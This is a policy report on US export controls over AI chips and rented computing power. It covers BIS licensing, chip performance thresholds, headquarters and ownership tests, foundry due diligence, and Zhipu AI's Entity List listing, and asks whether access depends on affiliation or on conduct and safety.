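# Nationality and political alignment as conditions of access to AI chips and computing power

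## How access to chips and computing power is controlled

Advanced AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of simple calculations at once, and AI developers need them by the thousand. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most powerful ones, chiefly to keep them away from China's military. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips and factories in Taiwan make them, but US rules also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so they bind sellers and buyers in much of the world. Companies also control access, because a chip maker or cloud provider with more orders than stock has to choose whom it serves. People disagree about whether all these decisions depend on where a developer comes from and whom it sides with, or on how it behaves and how safe its systems are.

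### Why developers need chips, and how they get them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, engineers repeatedly feed it data, measure how far its outputs fall short, and adjust the weights. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. By 2025, the largest developers had reached training runs of 10^26 operations. One H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years for a run of that size, and a cluster of 25,000 would need about 47 days. In practice the cluster would take a good deal longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The developer then needs more chips to run the finished model for users.

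A developer can buy AI chips and install them in a data centre, which takes a lot of capital and often years of building. It can also rent them from a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or from a neocloud, a specialised firm that rents out AI chips by the hour or under contract. Renting gives the developer remote access, meaning it uses the chips over a network.

Export controls let officials stop the shipment when someone buys a chip abroad, but a rented chip stays where it is, so there is no shipment to stop. US officials had noticed this gap by October 2023, when they cited reports of Chinese companies running data centres outside China on controlled chips. They had only partly closed it before November 2026, when a new rule covered renting through foreign data centres.

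### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company must get a licence before sending a listed chip to a listed place, including when it resells the chip from one foreign country to another. The seller normally applies, so an AI laboratory that wants Nvidia's chips usually appears in the application only as the end user.

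*Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets out how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles license applications. Officials examine the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party to the deal and any intelligence they hold. Within nine days of registering an application, they approve it, return it, notify the applicant that they intend to deny it, or refer it to other departments. Defense and State matter most for AI chips because both are concerned with goods that the EAR restricts for "regional stability", the category that includes the chip controls. The Department of Energy may also review applications. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its legal grounds, and BIS treats a department that makes no recommendation as having no objection.

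When the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, and a department that loses there can appeal, ultimately to the President. The limit for the whole process is 90 days, not counting the time officials spend checking on a buyer or waiting for assurances from a foreign government. BIS had become slower by mid-2026, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier.

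Before refusing a licence, BIS sends the applicant a letter giving the legal basis, as much of its reasoning as secrecy allows, and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to reply and can appeal a final denial. A buyer can therefore improve its case, for instance by accepting conditions on the licence.

How much discretion officials have over a licence application depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge the application on its merits with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of approval, whoever wants to refuse must justify it. The choice of policy can settle most cases before anyone reads the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain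 chip sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still needed a licence, but their chances of getting one changed.

The policy that applies to a buyer depends heavily on the EAR's country groups, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Group A:5 holds close partners such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Group D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Other D lists, for national security and missile concerns, include countries such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. BIS copies the membership of D:5 from the State Department's embargo list and does not base it on a country's AI companies. According to Miller & Chevalier, Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026, after the State Department had dropped it from the embargo list in November 2025.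 The change took any AI developer in Cambodia out of the strictest category, regardless of its conduct.

Controls of this sort encourage diversion, the passing of controlled goods to a user or country not allowed to have them. For example, a front company in a permitted country may order servers and send them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs for sellers, including a customer who never bought such chips before October 2022, a large order to a home address, and a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the servers. Concern about diversion also led BIS in 2023 to extend the licence requirement from China and Macau to most of the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, though it said it would generally presume approval of applications for most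 of the newly covered places.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To restrict "advanced" chips BIS needs a number. Its first attempt, in 2022, relied on a count of operations per second, and companies objected that the industry had no agreed meaning for an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with total processing performance (TPP):

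TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry usually counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest score.

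The H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, or about 16,000. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, but BIS does not count that figure, which assumes that many of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, equal to 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The US Bureau of Industry and Security added a second test because buyers could otherwise link many smaller chips together. This test divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres, and a data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the tightest controls if the result reaches 5.92. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, scores about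 19.

Total processing performance (TPP) can be added up across machines, so officials can also use it to set a limit for a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12 million (National Law Review, 2026), or roughly 760 H100s. TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed but not how fast it can fetch data from memory. By 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was limiting memory speed as well as TPP for some sales to China.

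### Four kinds of criterion

The performance criterion applies to the chip, whoever the buyer is. A gaming card with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside the AI chip controls, even when shipped to Beijing, while an H100 shipped there needs a licence.

Affiliation means a developer's nationality, headquarters, ownership or political alignment, or the alignment of its home country. US export rules for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, are one example of a condition based on affiliation. Under the June 2026 text of eCFR's *Regional stability*, a section of the US government's online code of regulations, exports of this memory to a site in China have a presumption of approval if the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside China and the other embargoed countries, but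 a presumption of denial if the recipient is a Chinese company, even one in the same industrial park.

A company's security record is how well it has kept chips and models from theft, resale and forbidden users. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, damaged its record in 2025 when it pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alleged that Cadence had reason to know that one customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university is on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Penalties and forfeitures totalled 140 million dollars.

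A developer's safety record is its history of testing its AI systems for dangerous behaviour, limiting that behaviour and reporting on it. A licensing rule based on safety records might require a developer to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, publish the result, and withhold the model if it would.

Official language often conflates security with safety. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a US rule of January 2025 as giving chips to those who accept "certain safety and security mitigations". But a developer can protect its chips and weights from theft without ever checking whether the model deceives its users, or test the model carefully and publish everything while leaving the weights on a badly protected server. Locks and customer checks help keep a model from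 people who shouldn't have it, but they don't change how it behaves for authorized users.

Security checks can also become checks on affiliation. In 2025, BIS told sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. This tests the cloud company's diligence in checking its users' nationality.

BIS has an argument for relying on affiliation. One commenter on the 2022 rule said many companies already ran sophisticated compliance programmes to keep their products from military users, which should reduce the need for further controls. BIS replied in 2023 that such programmes follow existing rules and cannot replace them. It added that China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology, made it much harder for exporters and officials to identify sales that would stay civilian.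 If nobody can observe what a buyer does with the chips, its home country may be the best evidence available. The argument is weaker where inspectors, meters or audits could supply better evidence, and it does not address whether a developer's AI systems are safe.

### Questions for each case

Most decisions mix these criteria, so it helps to put the same questions to every one.

- What triggers the restriction? Often it is a combination, as with a powerful chip and a buyer in an embargoed country. The test is which fact, if it were different, would lift the restriction.
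- Can the developer change the outcome by its own conduct? A data centre can install better locks or turn away a suspect customer. A company can hardly change the country of its parent. A presumption of denial leaves a formal opening, but an opening that no applicant ever gets through is worth little.
- Does safety testing count at all? The general licensing procedure covers the item, its use, the parties' reliability and intelligence about them, and does not name it. An official could perhaps treat careless testing as a sign of unreliability, but that would be discretion, and a developer could not plan around it.
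- What reason do the decision-makers give? A stated reason may not be the real one. It is at least on the record, where anyone can compare it with the reason for the previous decision.

### What drift would mean

Drift here means that the criteria for access, or the stated reasons for them, shift towards affiliation over time. The natural baseline for comparison is the first set of controls on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

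The original BIS rule applied to powerful chips bound for China, so a country's relations with Washington affected its access from the start. Restrictions depended on the chips' destination, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country could still buy them, while an American company's laboratory in Beijing could not do so freely. BIS gave mostly military reasons, citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, in nuclear and missile work and in faster military decisions. It also cited human rights abuses, but not poor testing of models by Chinese developers.

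A shift in the criteria for access would show in tests based on a company's ownership or political loyalties wherever it operates, or in a good security record counting for less than it used to. A shift in the reasons would show if officials spoke less of weapons and more of trade bargaining, alliances or loyalty. One can shift without the other. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on Entity List companies to firms in which they own half or more, then suspended the change less than two months later because of trade talks with China. Ownership remained the criterion, but the reason for applying it or not changed. Miller & Chevalier sees a wider pattern from January 2025 to June 2026, with export controls serving more as a tool of foreign policy and less as a response to national security concerns.

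That is a law firm's reading of many different measures, including an easing of controls on Syria. The label "foreign policy" is weak evidence on its own, because regional stability was already a foreign-policy heading in 2022. Tightening a rule does not in itself amount to drift, and loosening one does not reverse it, because BIS could let more chips into China and still decide every case by the buyer's nationality. BIS also keeps individual licensing decisions confidential, so a change in how officials use their discretion can go unseen for years. Most of the evidence has to come from published rules, court papers and what officials and companies choose to announce.

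## The headquarters test in the US chip rules

Under the October 2022 rules, a chip's destination largely determined whether the seller needed a licence. A year later, BIS added a headquarters test, which covers any company that is based in a named country or whose ultimate parent is based there, wherever the company operates. BIS has since used the same idea in its rules for chip factories and, in November 2026, for rented computing power.

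### From destination to parent company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of October 2023, effective that November, kept the controls on shipments to China and added a worldwide requirement. A seller needed a licence to send a controlled chip to any country if the chip was for an entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a country in group D:5. The requirement covered 22 arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, though BIS's reasons were about China. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, so the test covers a Frankfurt firm if a Shenzhen company owns the firm's Dubai parent.

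Suppose a Chinese online retailer's Singapore subsidiary orders 1,000 H100s for a data centre there. Under the 2022 rule, the seller could ship them without a licence. From November 2023 it had to apply for one, without the presumption of approval that BIS gave to most buyers outside the embargoed countries. A Singaporean-owned competitor could still buy the same chips without a licence. In November 2026 BIS put Singapore on a list of places with a high risk of diversion, so the competitor needed a licence too. Sales to American companies in Singapore still do not need one if the seller reports them.

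| Buyer of H100s | October 2022 | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| American company's branch in Singapore | No licence | No licence | No licence, if the seller reports |
| American company's laboratory in Beijing | Licence | Licence | Licence |

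As the last row shows, BIS added the headquarters test to the destination test and did not replace it.

The headquarters test still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls from that January. Some exporters wondered whether the test had lapsed with the rule, but the test was older, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a note on BIS guidance. The guidance applied the test to recipients in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

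In November 2026 BIS read the test broadly, writing that exports "for an entity" with a D:5 parent had always included sales on such an entity's behalf. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives BIS's examples, in which a Chinese company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, the retailer would have gained nothing by closing its subsidiary and paying a Singaporean firm to buy and run the chips for it. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls BIS's assertions about earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable".

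### Why BIS looked past the address

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security again gave military reasons. It feared that advanced AI models would be used in unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyber attacks, among other things. It also cited a February 2023 US intelligence assessment that China aimed to surpass the military capability of the United States and its allies.

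BIS had a more practical reason for extending the controls to foreign subsidiaries. Besides the reports of Chinese-run data centres abroad, it cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The 2022 rule largely allowed both practices, so the reports showed a gap in the rule more than misconduct by the companies. The gap was easy to use because registering a company in Singapore costs a few hundred dollars and often takes a day or two.

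China's military-civil fusion policy connects the two reasons. If the policy works as BIS believes, a retailer's data centre in Singapore could serve the Chinese military whatever the retailer intended when it bought the chips.

### The case for ignoring conduct

Under the headquarters test, BIS can refuse a company that has done nothing wrong. This seems unfair, but a newly registered subsidiary has no record of conduct to judge. If BIS refused only companies that had already misbehaved, a parent could open a new subsidiary after each refusal, and each would apply with a clean record.

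A buyer's good record is also weak evidence of what it will do with the chips. Chips last for years, and a cluster that ranks products for shoppers this year could train a military targeting model the next. Nothing crosses a border when the use changes, and an outsider may not notice. A seller can usually find out who owns its customer, though shell companies make this harder, but it can hardly monitor what the customer computes.

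A further argument holds even if every subsidiary is honest. If the Singapore cluster only ever does retail work, the parent no longer has to do that work on its chips in China and can use them for something else. If the US aims to limit the total computing power of companies that the Chinese government can call on, the subsidiary's own behaviour hardly matters.

That last argument is the best one for the headquarters test, but it is weaker for small orders, and it supports a limit on total computing power more directly than it supports refusing every sale. The rule also gives companies with Chinese parents little reason to install meters, admit auditors or test their models carefully, because those that do face the same licence requirement as those that don't.

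The headquarters test depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are based now, so a genuine move can take a company outside it even if the founders and engineers stay the same. Manus, a developer of AI agents founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can design its own and pay a foundry to make them. Foundries are factories that make chips to other firms' designs, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. US rules cover the advanced chips that foundries make, so a foundry has to know whether a design is powerful enough to need a licence.

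In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. It later decided that customers could evade this test too easily. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it noted that some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the performance threshold. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and have a packaging company, which encloses and connects finished chips, build it into a stronger product. Contracts could bar the foundry from examining the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. BIS also reported persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies. TSMC had already faced this problem in October 2024, when it stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a component matching one that Sophgo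 had ordered turned up in a processor made by Huawei, which is on the Entity List.

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. According to the law firm WSGR, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made with a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer is a controlled AI chip, which needs a licence for export to any country. Phone processors often use processes this advanced, so the presumption covers many harmless chips, and BIS provided ways to overcome it.

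The first way to clear a design was for a foundry, or a packaging company on a BIS list, to show that the chip's transistor count was low enough. The limit is around 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year and on whether the chip uses high-bandwidth memory, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC could clear some Chinese designs this way, because a designer's home country did not rule it out.

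The designer's own status offered another way. "Approved" designers apply to BIS, and a government committee reviews each one. Nvidia, AMD and Apple are on the list, as are MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, but no company from mainland China. "Authorized" designers did not at first need an individual review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS implements additional due diligence measures*, a designer qualifies if it meets these conditions:

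- Its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5. Group A:1 holds most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls.
- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and has no ultimate parent there.
- It agrees to give the foundry information about the order, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

Only the third condition concerns conduct. A Dutch start-up that has never exported anything can meet all the conditions, but an Israeli company with a clean twenty-year record cannot.

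Authorized status is temporary, though. To keep it past a cutoff date, a designer must have applied for approval. BIS first set the cutoff at April 2026 and later moved it to 31 December 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). After that, an applicant can count as authorized for only 180 days. So a designer in a favoured country can operate without an individual review only for a limited time.

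### The tightening of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule of 19 November, mainly covers rented computing power, but it also changed the foundry presumption. It left designers located in countries where AI chips already need a licence with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the affected routes depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS wanted to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

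Before the change, TSMC could check that certain Chinese designs fell below the US thresholds. It can no longer do so for the affected customers, which need a licence unless an exception applies, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two people familiar with the matter said TSMC had told staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers had licences. Chinese designers would generally have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had still been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until then.

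TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia.

This shifts the test from a chip's performance towards its designer's affiliation. A Chinese firm that designs a modest processor for cars could once show that the chip was too weak to matter. Now the firm can fall under the licensing system because of its home country, even if nobody doubts its description of the chip. BIS had evidence that designers misrepresented their chips, and Sophgo's case suggests that a foundry may not find out until too late, but the rule also covers honest designers.

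TSMC also held shipments for non-Chinese designers while it reviewed them, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Israel is not in group A:5, and because it is not a Wassenaar member, it is not in A:1 either, so its designers cannot be "authorized". Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that do not already have "approved" status.

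Israel can nevertheless buy AI chips on a large scale. Nvidia said at the end of November that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its processors there by 2030, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Washington may see different risks in hosting chips than in designing them. It is at least as likely that BIS reused country lists drawn up for other purposes, and that these happened to disadvantage Israel. Either way, Israeli designers can overcome the restriction by getting individual approval.

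### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

China challenged the 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022, ten months before BIS published the headquarters test. The case, DS615, largely concerns three articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods.

If the United States lets a product go freely to one WTO member, Article I of the GATT generally requires it to do the same for the like product going to another. Article XI bars most restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes, and a licence that officials normally refuse looks very much like such a restriction. Without an exception, the United States would struggle to defend the controls.

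The exception is Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment and war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States holds that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies and that a WTO panel should not review that judgment. The United States agreed to talk to China but maintained that the dispute concerned national security and was unsuitable for WTO settlement.

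WTO panels have disagreed with that view. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit trade, a panel held that it could check whether one of the listed circumstances existed, and found that one did. Three days before China filed its complaint, other panels rejected the US security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency grave enough to qualify. The United States has a better argument on AI chips, which clearly have military uses, but it would have to stretch the idea of indirect military supply to cover a shipment to an online retailer. Much would depend on how far a panel accepted the US account of military-civil fusion.

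China could have asked for a WTO panel on the US chip rules from February 2023, but in 2025 the WTO still listed the dispute as being in consultations, the first stage. China may not be eager for a ruling, since it relies on security arguments for its own export controls on minerals such as gallium and rare earths. Winning might also achieve little, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the ruling without legal force, as the United States did over steel.

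The headquarters test would be harder to attack under GATT Article I than the 2022 controls are, because Article I compares goods by destination country, while the test separates buyers in the same country by who owns them. A claim under Article XI might fit better, but it would concern exports to Singapore, so Singapore might be the more natural complainant.

### Nationality or government control

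Critics can fairly object that the headquarters test punishes companies for their nationality, but it does not depend on the nationality of individuals. A company that a Chinese citizen founds in California passes the test. The chip rules do restrict some individuals by nationality, but these are Americans, who need a licence to support certain advanced chip manufacturing in China even when they live abroad. When a commenter complained that this singled people out for their citizenship, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that being a "U.S. person" brings responsibilities as well as benefits.

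Defenders of the test can argue that the location of a company's parent is a proxy for a government's legal control over the company. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work. A parent company in Shenzhen would find it hard to openly refuse a demand for such help, and it can usually direct its subsidiary in Singapore, replacing the managers if necessary. The subsidiary's managers may therefore be unable to keep their promises to the seller, even if they made them sincerely.

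This is a serious reply for Chinese companies, but it doesn't explain where BIS draws the line. Group D:5 follows the State Department's arms embargoes, so it includes Libya and Haiti, whose governments struggle to control their own territory, let alone the foreign subsidiaries of local firms. Direct state ownership doesn't disqualify companies elsewhere. In November 2026, according to the WSJ, Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, including at least 100,000 for QAI, the state's own AI company. So the concern is control by a government that Washington regards as hostile, with more weight on the hostility than on the control.

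The headquarters test is a judgement about governments, so a company cannot satisfy it by behaving well. A company could still address the concern about control if there were a procedure for doing so. The Pentagon has one for defence contractors with foreign owners. Under some arrangements, American citizens with security clearances take over the owner's voting rights, and the parent loses access to sensitive work. BIS could in theory attach similar terms to a chip licence, such as outside directors, metered use and inspections. These terms would not address the argument about total computing power, and few officials would trust them against a determined Chinese parent. But they would distinguish companies that a foreign government can direct from those that merely have an owner in its territory, which the headquarters test cannot do.

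## Zhipu and the Entity List

Unlike the headquarters test, which covers every company with a parent in a named country, the Entity List names organisations one at a time. Officials give a reason for each addition, so on paper it is a test of conduct. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, had signed international AI safety promises eight months before BIS put it on the list.

### How a company gets on the list, and off it

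BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, a section of the EAR, sets the legal standard. To list an organisation, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They do not have to prove an offence. The section's five examples include supporting terrorists, supplying conventional weapons against US interests, obstructing a US check on where goods ended up, and conduct that risks breaking the export rules.

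The examples are mostly things a company does, but they are only illustrative, and "foreign policy interests" can be read broadly. A company can also be listed for something outside its control, such as its government's repeated refusal to let US officials inspect it. BIS cannot use this section against an American company.

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add to the Entity List or remove from it. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes officials from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Any member department can propose a name, and the committee has 30 days to vote. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President.

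A listed company can write to the committee to ask for removal. The usual ground for removal is that the company has stopped the activity it was listed for and is unlikely to resume it. The same departments that listed the company decide the request, and if they refuse, the company cannot use BIS's ordinary appeals procedure.

BIS normally requires a licence to send a listed company anything subject to the EAR, and reviews applications with a presumption of denial. This requirement covers many more items than the chip controls do. An American shop can send an office laptop to most companies in Beijing without a licence, but it needs one to send the same laptop to a listed company.

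### Zhipu's promises and its listing

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM family of language models. In May 2024 it signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. They promised to test their most advanced models for severe risks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

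BIS announced Zhipu's listing on 15 January 2025, less than a month before the Paris deadline and five days before the Biden administration left office. The rule (Federal Register, 2025) has ten entries for Zhipu and its subsidiaries. BIS said it listed them because they advanced China's military modernisation through the "development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research".

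BIS gave no further explanation for listing Zhipu and named no military customer, contract or weapon. For a Beijing optics company listed in the same rule, it at least identified a project, the joint development of lithography technology for advanced chip factories. The committee that decides on listings may have had secret evidence about Zhipu, since the standard for listing requires specific facts but does not require BIS to publish them. Outsiders cannot tell whether Zhipu had worked for the Chinese military or whether officials thought that any leading Chinese AI laboratory would end up helping it.

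Zhipu said it strongly opposed the decision and called it factually baseless, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion*. It also said the listing would not have a substantial impact on its business, as Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Tencent-Backed AI Startup as Tech Curbs Deepen* (2025) reported. That was plausible, though companies often say such things to reassure investors, because the chip controls already kept Zhipu from buying Nvidia's best processors. Zhipu kept releasing models. GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, then fell behind schedule, and a source blamed new US limits on renting chips abroad for a possible delay into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The listing seems to have hurt Zhipu less than the later limits on renting, probably because it restricts goods that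 suppliers send to the company and does little to stop it using chips in someone else's data centre.

### Whether the safety commitments counted

Nothing in the public record suggests that Zhipu's safety commitments counted for or against it. BIS did not mention them in the rule or in its press statement, and none of the five examples in the regulation concerns testing AI systems. BIS could not have judged whether Zhipu had kept its promise to publish a framework, because the deadline had not arrived.

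A perfect safety record would not have answered BIS's charge, because the commitments deal with what a model might do and BIS was worried about who would benefit from it. A developer can test a model carefully for help with biological weapons, withhold it if it fails, and then sell an army a version that passes.

Zhipu also has few ways to get off the list. If it was listed for advanced AI research that the Chinese military can use, it would have to stop that research or show that the military does not use it. The latter would be very hard to prove to officials who believe that China's military-civil fusion policy gives the armed forces access to civilian technology.

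It also matters whose military a developer helps. Mistral, the French developer, signed the same commitments in Seoul and has an agreement to supply AI to France's armed forces, and nobody expects BIS to list it for that. This makes sense from Washington's point of view, since export controls exist partly to keep rivals' armies weaker than those of the United States and its allies. But it means that although the finding is about conduct, helping a military counts against a developer only if the developer comes from a rival country.

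Later claims about Zhipu concern its ties to the Chinese state more than any military work. Lamba (2025), in *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*, reported OpenAI's claim that Zhipu had received more than 1.4 billion dollars of state investment and was selling AI systems to governments in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. OpenAI competes for the same customers. OpenAI also said Zhipu presented itself as a "responsible, transparent and audit-ready" alternative, and described this as part of a Chinese effort to lock in emerging markets.

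In the rule that listed Zhipu, BIS also removed three Indian organisations, including the country's main nuclear research centre. It justified the removals mainly by the benefits of cooperating with India on energy and critical minerals. In *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said the changes showed "there are consequences for supporting the PRC's military modernization" and incentives for working with the United States. So BIS was already openly using the list for diplomacy before the second Trump administration.

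### The Affiliates Rule

BIS made ten entries for Zhipu because a listing applied only to the organisations it named. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying American goods until BIS found it and listed it, and a listed company could register new subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to foreign firms at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones.

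The 50% Rule adds together the stakes of listed owners. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30 and 20 per cent of a firm, which together bring it under the rule. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second firm, and the second owns half of a third, the third is covered, although the listed company's indirect share of it is only a quarter. If a listed company owns 49 per cent of a firm and picks its whole board, the firm is not automatically covered, because the test is ownership, not control. Firms in the United States are exempt.

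The rule made sellers responsible for tracing ownership. An exporter that knew a customer might have a listed owner had to find out how much of the customer that owner held, and might need a licence if it could not. When several listed companies owned a firm, the strictest of their restrictions applied.

This restriction is based on ownership, but it differs from the headquarters test because the owner was supposedly listed for something it did. The subsidiary is restricted because of its owner's conduct, without any finding about its own. BIS wanted to prevent diversion, and stopping a listed company from buying through a new subsidiary is a sensible way to do that. Ties to the United States or its allies did affect the transition, though. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues, describes a temporary licence that let many transactions continue in certain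 allied countries and in joint ventures with American or allied companies.

The rule was in force for six weeks. On 30 October 2025, after trade talks, the United States announced that it would suspend the rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. The US suspension took effect on 10 November and covered the whole rule, so subsidiaries of listed companies from countries outside the deal also benefited.

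Under the Federal Register (2025) notice, the restrictions were to return automatically on 10 November 2026. But on 23 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China had extended their truce to 10 January 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026), and on 5 November BIS extended the suspension to the same date. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, such as a lower risk that listed companies would buy through their subsidiaries.

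### The listings that Commerce held back

The truce also seems to have affected which companies went on the list. By Miller & Chevalier's counts, BIS added 143 organisations between March and October 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported, citing sources, that the End-User Review Committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but Commerce had not published the additions.

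The committee must vote within 30 days, and its decision counts as every department's consent to publish. But BIS drafts the change to the list, and the procedure sets no deadline for publishing it, so a company can keep buying after the committee has voted to list it.

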